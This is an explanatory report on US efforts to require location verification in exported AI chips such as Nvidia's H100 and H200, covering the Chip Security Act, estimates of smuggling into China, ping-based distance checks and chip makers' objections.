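# Government-linked monitoring in exported AI chips: why makers and buyers accept or resist it, and how rival chips affect the choice

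## AI chip exports, smuggling and how a chip's location can be checked

An AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series. The American company AMD and the Chinese company Huawei make rival chips. The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them there. Members of Congress therefore want exported chips to include a way to check their location. Chip makers, foreign buyers and foreign governments disagree about whether such a feature is safe, what it would cost, and whether it would lead customers to buy chips without it.

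### The controls and the trade they cover

Export controls require government approval to sell certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022. The department tightened them a year later. The official reason is military. The regulations treat the transfer of advanced AI processors to China as an unacceptable risk to national security, according to the Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement of a smuggling case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a second aim, to preserve an American lead in the technology, and describes the targets as specialised chips such as the H100, rather than the GPUs in gaming computers. That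 distinction has become less clear for the most powerful gaming cards. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, describe an indictment of October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers, some of which held RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells to gamers.

The rules have also moved back and forth, and each change alters what a smuggled chip is worth to a Chinese buyer. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Washington later decided to allow sales of the stronger H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that this helps Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to slow China's drive to build its own chips.

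An Nvidia chip may pass through several firms before it reaches the company that uses it. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy complete machines containing the chips from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy from resellers, which are small firms around the world that get their stock from a few large distributors. Most of the manufacturing takes place outside the United States, so American officers may never have physical access to the goods. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that each sale along the way creates an opportunity for diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user for which the export was not approved.

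Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described a common smuggling route through Southeast Asia in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. He said consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

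Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's diversion of chips only if they knew the reseller intended it, although they must ask about warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable, but to trace chips through them, US officials need company records and access to sites abroad, which requires help from other governments. BIS has little money for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough.

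### How many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, without naming its author. It fits the central figure in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks computing power: 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI also expresses the total in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to one H100. On that measure the median is 660,000 and the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would amount to about a third of China's total AI computing power. (A similar-looking number, 452,000, comes from an analyst at ChinaTalk, but it counts H100-equivalents; his figure for chips is 378,000.)

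Epoch AI's published estimate combines two calculations. For the first, it listed every public allegation that chips had left legitimate channels, which covered about 157,000 chips. It lowered that total because some claims may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggled chips. The second uses reporters' counts of sellers of banned chips in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. It ran each calculation many times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the allegations and about 700,000 from the seller counts.

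Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If half of all smuggling is detected, the true total is twice the detected amount; if a tenth is detected, it is ten times as large. Two cases, one involving Super Micro servers and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of allegations. The Megaspeed entry is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs the company had imported and the servers and racks Nvidia found, which were equivalent to about 86,000.

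The published estimates are close to one another, but they are not fully independent. The seller-based half of Epoch AI's model follows an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk built on that model too. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain such a gap, but the gap doesn't show how many chips were in the servers. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems likely, but a more exact figure would require guessing how much smuggling investigators have missed.

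In March 2026 the Department of Justice charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went first to Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Headlines usually cite that figure, but it is the value of the purchases, not of the servers diverted. The department gives a diversion figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted.

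The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to satisfy auditors, once for the manufacturer's own compliance team and again for a Commerce Department inspection. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, that Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that in December prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Sam Shao, who allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Epoch AI had treated the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases as separate, so some chips may appear twice in its list.

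Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in cases like these investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. US authorities have sometimes tried to track the goods in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* quotes an August 2025 Reuters report that officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Investigators need a warrant or the company's consent to place such a tracker, which travels with the cargo and does not alter the chip. Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it knew of no government trackers in its shipments.

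### Five functions that the debate runs together

"Tracking" in this dispute can refer to anything from a temperature reading to a remote off switch, and a buyer who objects to one of these may not object to another. Strictly, a monitoring feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its software that reports the chip's location or condition to someone other than its operator. Usage limits and kill switches go beyond monitoring because they restrict or disable the chip.

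| Function | What it reports or does | Status for AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows roughly where a chip is, or rules out places where it cannot be | Inspections in use; ping-based checks in prototype |
| Telemetry | Reports temperature, power use, workload level, errors and software versions | In products, as an option |
| Attestation | Gives a cryptographically signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware | In products |
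| Usage limit | Slows or blocks some work, for example outside an approved region | Proposals and simulations |
| Kill switch | Lets an outsider disable the chip remotely | Proposals; Nvidia denies that its GPUs have one |

Nvidia already combines telemetry and attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program on its servers that streams readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects. For attestation, the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on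 Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation; owners of the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get only telemetry.

Passing such a test does not show where a chip is, because Nvidia's signed measurements cover identity, firmware and configuration but not physical location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. An untampered chip would pass as readily in Shenzhen as in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which draws on Reuters, reported that Nvidia had demonstrated a location feature in private but had not yet deployed it. By September 2026, Nvidia had confirmed the development work, according to Avellar and Grunewald. "Attestation" also has a looser sense. The Chip Security Act, a bill under consideration for the Senate's annual defence legislation, would accept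 inspections, company attestations or ping signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Those company attestations are a firm's declarations and involve no cryptography.

Proposals for usage limits usually build on location checks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the first detailed study of such checks for AI chips, raised "region locking" as a later option. A chip that could not prove its location would stop working, or lose some capability such as the speed of its links to other chips, until its owner resolved the problem. IAPS cited ink cartridges as an everyday precedent, since many work only in printers from the same sales region. Rajaraman and colleagues have worked out a version in which each successful location check gives the chip a short-lived permit to compute. The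 chip halts when the permit expires and resumes after the next successful check. They have tested the timing in simulation but have not built any hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a more ambitious idea, called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor beside the chip would enforce rules remotely.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours location checks but not a power to shut chips down. He told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that location checks add no real new opening for attackers, whereas a shutdown power could be misused by whoever holds it or fall into the wrong hands. Chip makers dispute his claim about location checks. Nvidia groups the functions together in its denial, writing in December 2025 that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology,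 kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way for an outsider to read from or control a device.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Most proposals for locating a chip use the speed of light rather than satellite positioning, because satellite signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically a new random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key it stores and sends the result back. The landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive and checks the signature to confirm that the reply is fresh and came from the holder of that key.

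The time sets a maximum distance. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip could be much closer, but it cannot be 1,500 km away, because a reply from that distance would take at least 15 ms.

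In practice, the 10 ms includes time for the chip to sign, for data to wait in router queues, and for the signal to follow cables that seldom run straight. If these take up 4 ms, only 6 ms reflects straight-line distance, and the chip is within 600 km. The landmark cannot separate these delays from the total, so its calculation treats all 10 ms as travel and gives a limit of 1,000 km. That limit is looser than necessary but still correct. Extra delay of this sort can only make a chip look as if it might be farther away than it is, so an owner who slows the replies on purpose gains no proof that the chip is nearby. AI Frontiers notes that a chip whose possible location spans half the globe would raise suspicion.

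If a chip is sold to a data centre in Singapore and the landmark is in the same city, a 10 ms reply means the chip could be anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, in much of Sumatra or even in Jakarta. The check cannot distinguish a chip in Singapore from one moved to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but it does rule out China. Apart from disputed islands in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese territory is Hainan, a little under 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take more than 19 ms. A reply from Hong Kong or Shenzhen would take about 26 ms. The same landmark could be used to show that a chip sold to Kuala Lumpur is not in China, provided that the chip's replies took less than 19 ms.

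A reply after 25 ms would be inconclusive. The chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes Hainan, but a chip in Malaysia on a congested line might reply just as slowly. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on distance, or add landmarks elsewhere, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. Slow networks can make the method useless even for honest owners. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulations of ordinary 5G mobile service, replies took between 27 and 57 ms, so even the fastest would place a chip only within 2,700 km. A low-latency 5G configuration cut the typical reply time to 3.65 ms, which would place a chip within about 365 km.

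IAPS estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, which is far coarser than satellite positioning. It says that pinpointing any chip anywhere on earth remains hard, but showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier. Export enforcement needs little more than that. Transformer reports that others have since demonstrated a simple version of the method on H100s, using rented Google servers as the landmarks.

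These location checks work only if the right chip sends the reply. The signature ties the reply to a key that is supposed never to leave the chip, but Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying each chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. The paper's program makes the parts of a GPU compete to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The maker would record several patterns for each chip before sale, and a landmark would later request one of them, chosen unpredictably.

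On 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the correct chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The result is promising, but the sample is small, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that the patterns survive shipping, ageing and temperature changes, or that they stay distinct across many thousands of chips. Timing is also an obstacle, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A one per cent variation in running time is 29 ms, which is equivalent to 2,900 km in the distance bound. With that much error, the check would not show whether the Singapore chip had stayed in place or gone to Shenzhen.

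IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald all acknowledge that determined, well-funded opponents can evade ping checks, but they argue that the checks would make smuggling more expensive and help a small agency decide where to look first. CSET also rated pings and physical inspections above the other methods it compared. Pings reach only chips that are installed, powered and connected, so they cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, the stage at which the Super Micro servers were allegedly moved to different boxes. If a chip never comes online at its declared address, that is a reason to investigate, though an innocent construction delay would look the same.

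Location checks depend on decisions by both the maker and the buyer. The maker has to build the feature in, which means writing the firmware, managing the keys and arranging for landmarks. The buyer has to choose a chip with the feature, connect it to a network where it can respond to checks, and leave the feature running. From here on, "uptake" means both decisions. US law can compel an American maker to build the feature in, but it has much less power over a customer in Kuala Lumpur or Riyadh, who may be able to buy from another maker.

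## The case for requiring location checks

The main attempt to make chipmakers add location checks is the Chip Security Act. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the original, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), that May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House bill. Its backers include John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. As of 9 December 2026 the act was not law, but it was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

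Outside Congress, support comes largely from national-security and conservative groups. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, promoted a coalition letter in June that called for chip controls in the defence bill. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar request to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the majority leader, Steve Scalise. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also wants a mandate. Companies in the tracking business want one too, and NBC News reported on 18 June 2026 that they had written a letter supporting the bill. These companies know the technology, but they would also profit from a law that required others to buy it.

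### Why supporters want a mandate

Supporters of location checks argue that export controls that depend on documents are weak. An exporter applying for a licence states who will receive the chips and where, and after delivery the government mostly has to trust that statement. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States exports such chips at all, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

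The Super Micro case is the best example for this argument. The replicas that allegedly fooled the auditors had no working GPUs, and therefore no keys to sign a landmark's challenge. The smugglers could have forwarded the challenge to the real servers in China, but the reply would have taken longer than one from a machine in Southeast Asia should. The buyer also could not have blamed a failed check on an unfinished building, since it was presenting the servers to inspectors as installed. A ping check would probably have exposed this scheme, provided nobody had extracted the keys from the real chips.

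Supporters also argue that BIS cannot inspect enough sites. Suppose, for illustration, that exported chips sit at 2,000 sites and the bureau can inspect 100 a year. If it picks sites at random, it will visit each one about once every 20 years. If location checks clear 1,900 sites, it can visit the remaining 100 within a year. Real checks would produce false alarms from slow networks and broken servers, so the list of suspicious sites would be longer, but using it would still be better than picking sites at random.

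Supporters regard the intrusion as small compared with these gains. A ping doesn't require anyone to read the customer's data or see what model the chip is running, and the maker can add the function through software or firmware. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In March, its trade association had called the mandates potentially infeasible.

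Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with Nvidia's confirmation that it has been developing a location feature. The technical dispute is therefore more about whether the system would stay secure and reliable across very large numbers of chips than whether a chip can respond to a ping.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Moolenaar said the bill advances President Trump's AI Action Plan by implementing location verification. The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using location verification features on advanced AI chips. It did not call for a legal requirement.

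Even a perfect location check would address only part of the problem that supporters describe. FDD Action lists four ways in which China is trying to close the gap in AI: smuggling, remote use of chips through cloud services, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and domestic chip production. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and that chip can pass every location check while doing the work that the controls are meant to prevent. Smuggling is still a large part of the problem, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of its share of China's computing power.

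Location checks could also help sellers. An official deciding whether to license a sale to a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf has to weigh the benefits against the risk that the chips will end up in China. If a location check lowers that risk, the official could approve some applications that would otherwise be refused. Cotton's text included the hope that verification would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners. If that is right, Nvidia and its customers would benefit from a monitoring feature and have a reason to adopt it beyond legal compulsion.

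### What the bill would require

Cotton's bill was short and strict. Later drafts gave companies more ways to comply and the Commerce Department more discretion. Many of the changes that survived were made in a marked-up House draft of 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The most detailed later wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the defence bill in late June. This amendment is a guide to the provision in the December bill, but negotiators could revise it afterwards, so the exact wording may differ.

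| Provision | May 2025, Senate bill | July 2025, House draft | June 2026, House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Site audits as a way to comply | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Duty on licence holders | Duty on licence holders | Commerce may impose a duty |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Act does not direct Commerce to require them | Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
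| Easier exports for monitored chips | Stated hope, later recommendations | Possible faster licensing as well | Recommendations only |

The June amendment covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, if they fall under certain export classification numbers and their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A gaming card sold on its own would also be exempt, which could matter in cases like the October 2026 indictment, where some of the servers held gaming cards. Whether the act covered such a server would probably depend on how its builder marketed it. Chips inside the United States are exempt too. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip already running abroad unless the chip changed hands or moved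 again.

The central term is "chip security mechanism", and it is much wider than a ping. The June text lists these ways to comply:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American-based company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, if the company keeps continuous control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
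- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce names.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that any one of these may be enough. Commerce decides which, and it may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to certify that its chips are accounted for, while a Malaysian company that bought the same servers might have to run a ping check. If Commerce chose audits and attestations for everyone, the act could take effect without adding any function to any chip, so describing it as a law that puts trackers in chips covers only one possible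 outcome.

That flexibility makes the bill easier for companies to accept, but it weakens the argument from the Super Micro case, because an audit is the kind of check the defendants allegedly fooled. Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator would have time to prepare. She notes that nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules, but the June text does not oblige it to.

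The wording of the main duty also changed between March and June 2026. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, required a mechanism that allows reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June text, the duty applies "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce must send to Congress. Those recommendations must be technically feasible and cost-effective, and must protect American leadership in the technology. A department that disliked pings could therefore recommend lighter checks, whereas under the March wording it would have had to explain why stronger ones were impracticable.

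Commerce would begin its assessment on the day the act became law, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. It would then review possible improvements, with a first report due two years after enactment, and have up to two more years to require them. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the final rule would be due in late December 2027, and a stronger mechanism might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman considers these periods far too long given how quickly AI is advancing, although Commerce could act before the deadlines.

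Cotton's bill required anyone with an export licence to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The June text is weaker in that Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement but doesn't have to. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial written after the March committee vote, said the act would require chipmakers to report, which the June text does not guarantee. If Commerce did impose the duty, though, it could be stronger than Cotton's, because it would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A company would then have to account for a chip that had only stopped responding, whereas Cotton's bill would not have required a report without credible information of wrongdoing.

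Both U.S. Senator Cotton's bill and the June amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a central record of covered chips, including the location and current user of each. The bill would let the department demand the necessary information from holders of export licences or other authorisations. The amendment extends that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. It directs Commerce to seek public comments on how companies should share information securely and to propose ways of applying the rules in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws. It does not specify who would operate the landmark servers, how long Commerce could keep the record or which other agencies could consult it, so foreign buyers would have to wait for the regulations to learn these details.

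The clause on kill switches responds to Cotton's original bill, which required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways of verifying workloads, meaning what a chip is being used for. If Commerce judged such measures appropriate, it would have had to require them. The June amendment drops both items from the study and makes requiring improvements optional. It adds that nothing in the section may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing means limiting a chip's operation to an approved area. Another clause applies the same limit to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

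This clause prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring kill switches, but it does not ban them, and a separate clause leaves the department's powers under other export laws untouched. A buyer who worries that a location check could grow into a shutdown power can take some comfort from how the text has changed, but has no promise that binds a later administration.

Huizenga's amendment also allows for the possibility that customers might turn elsewhere. Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones, and it could waive the requirements altogether if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Because all three findings are required, a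 few lost sales to Huawei would not be enough for a waiver. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Whether monitored chips would win more licences

The claim that verification will increase exports weakened in successive drafts. Cotton's bill stated it among its opening declarations, which create no legal duties, and said only that the mechanisms "may help" to detect smuggling and so allow more flexible controls. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 2025 came closest to a bargain by directing Commerce to develop incentives for companies to adopt improved mechanisms, "potentially" including faster licensing for chips that used them. When the House committee approved the bill, Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* still cited the promise of larger shipments as part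 of the bill's text.

The June amendment omits both that declaration and the reference to faster licences. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations for loosening controls on chips with security mechanisms. It would also have to develop incentives for adopting the mechanisms. The amendment doesn't specify these incentives, but they could include quicker licences. A company that complied would gain no right to a faster decision, a larger quota or access to a new country.

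Past licensing decisions give the claim some indirect support. In 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" scheme to foreign data centres, so that operators who passed vetting and accepted on-site reviews could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. In both cases officials granted access in return for assurances, but these came from vetting, inspections and reports about the buyer. The Gulf approvals were also part of a wider diplomatic relationship, so neither case shows that a signal from the chip itself would have changed the decision.

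Decisions about China are evidence against this. Washington changed its mind about the H20 and the H200 without needing a location check, and trade policy and relations with Beijing seem to have mattered more. But a location check was never likely to help with sales to China, because its purpose is to show that a chip is somewhere else. Any benefit would be in sales to third countries, where officials want to sell but fear the chips will be diverted.

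The rest of the defence bill makes a general loosening look less likely in the near term. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), it also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Exporters would face several new restrictions in return for possible flexibility later.

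So the argument that monitoring benefits sellers is plausible but largely untested. It would be much stronger if Commerce published a rule that, for example, guaranteed an answer within a fixed number of days to applications for chips with working location checks. Nvidia could then compare the cost of the feature with the value of selling sooner, and a customer in Riyadh would have its own reason to leave the feature on. Without such a rule, the companies would be accepting a requirement without knowing whether they would benefit.

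### How smuggling cases moved the bill

The act advanced while a smuggling case was in the news. An amendment drafted in August 2025 would have added it to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), but the amendment did not become law. Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions in that bill. The Business Times reports that the company, with White House backing, led the effort to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

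In March 2026 prosecutors charged the Super Micro co-founder. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act with support from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributed the bill's new urgency to the indictment. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), issued the day before the vote, had urged committee members to vote for it. The bill still had no clear route through the Senate. Cotton's version had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in May 2025, and in mid-November 2026 the act was still only under consideration for inclusion in the Senate's defence bill.

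Missing GPUs from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, form a large part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced wider compliance efforts on 30 November.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the Chip Security Act and two other export bills for the defence package shortly before he led the public hearing. The Business Times attributes lawmakers' support for the package to bipartisan criticism of Jensen Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had obeyed export law. The affair gave lawmakers no new evidence that location checks work, but it made it harder for Nvidia to argue that the government should rely on the company's own vigilance. It also drew attention to a case where a check would have been useful, because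 regular pings to the GPUs that Megaspeed had imported could have shown much earlier which ones were no longer responding from Southeast Asia.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld say it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. McGuire said negotiators had softened another export measure, on chipmaking equipment, before including it. The House could vote within days, but the one-year deadline would start only after both chambers had passed the same text and the president had signed it.

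## The case of chip makers against a mandate

Two Washington trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), lead the opposition to the Chip Security Act. The SIA represents 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue, according to Isaacs (2025), its vice president for government affairs. ITI's 80 members include chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia belongs to both groups. Both condemn smuggling and want better enforcement of existing controls, but the SIA (2026) said in March that it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

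Chip makers argue that the technology is unproven, would make chips less secure, would cost too much, and would destroy foreign customers' trust and send them to rivals. The first three claims concern engineering and its cost, so tests and financial accounts could largely settle them. The fourth is a prediction about buyers. A location check could work perfectly and still lose sales if customers in Riyadh or Jakarta disliked the idea.

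### Whether the technology is ready

In July 2025 the SIA, the technology lobby TechNet and five other associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer, they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. They gave little weight to successful demonstrations in controlled settings, because a real system would have to cope with tens of millions of chips and servers and with smugglers trying to defeat it. They also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", with little or no connection to the internet, so their chips could not respond to a ping.

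An air gap does limit pings, but chips behind one could still comply with the bill if the Commerce Department accepted site audits instead. The associations' demand for proof at global scale is harder to defend. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls it a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. The associations also ask for tests against people trying to cheat, and the Fund's reply does not answer that request. A pilot with a few thousand chips and a hired team of attackers could provide those tests without a global roll-out.

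Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, raised two further objections in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). The first is that an operator could route location signals through proxy networks. This would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but not one that times the reply, because the detour would delay it. The second, stronger objection is that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties, and its location would be the same in both cases.

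Nvidia privately assured Representative Bill Foster that of course it could implement the bill's safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the SIA's phrase "potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not publicly confirmed the remark. But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had already told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was built into Nvidia's products, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary encryption key is already in its processors.

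Both statements could be true, because the SIA speaks for many companies besides Nvidia. A designer would have much more to build if its chips lacked a protected signing key or if it had no service for checking signatures. AMD, Intel and the smaller designers have been far less prominent in this dispute than Nvidia, and the associations' statements are not a reliable guide to their individual views. ITI said in a note attached to a September 2025 letter that the letter reflected its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company.

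### Security and cost

Nvidia's fullest public argument is an August 2025 blog post by David Reber Jr., *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who stole control of them could use them against the hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres that depend on the chips. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. As a historical example, he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access.

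Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. China suspected that the chips had hidden controls, while the US was considering making controls compulsory. A sweeping denial of backdoors and kill switches answered both governments, but it largely left out location checks. As Transformer noted, checking location with a timed ping requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

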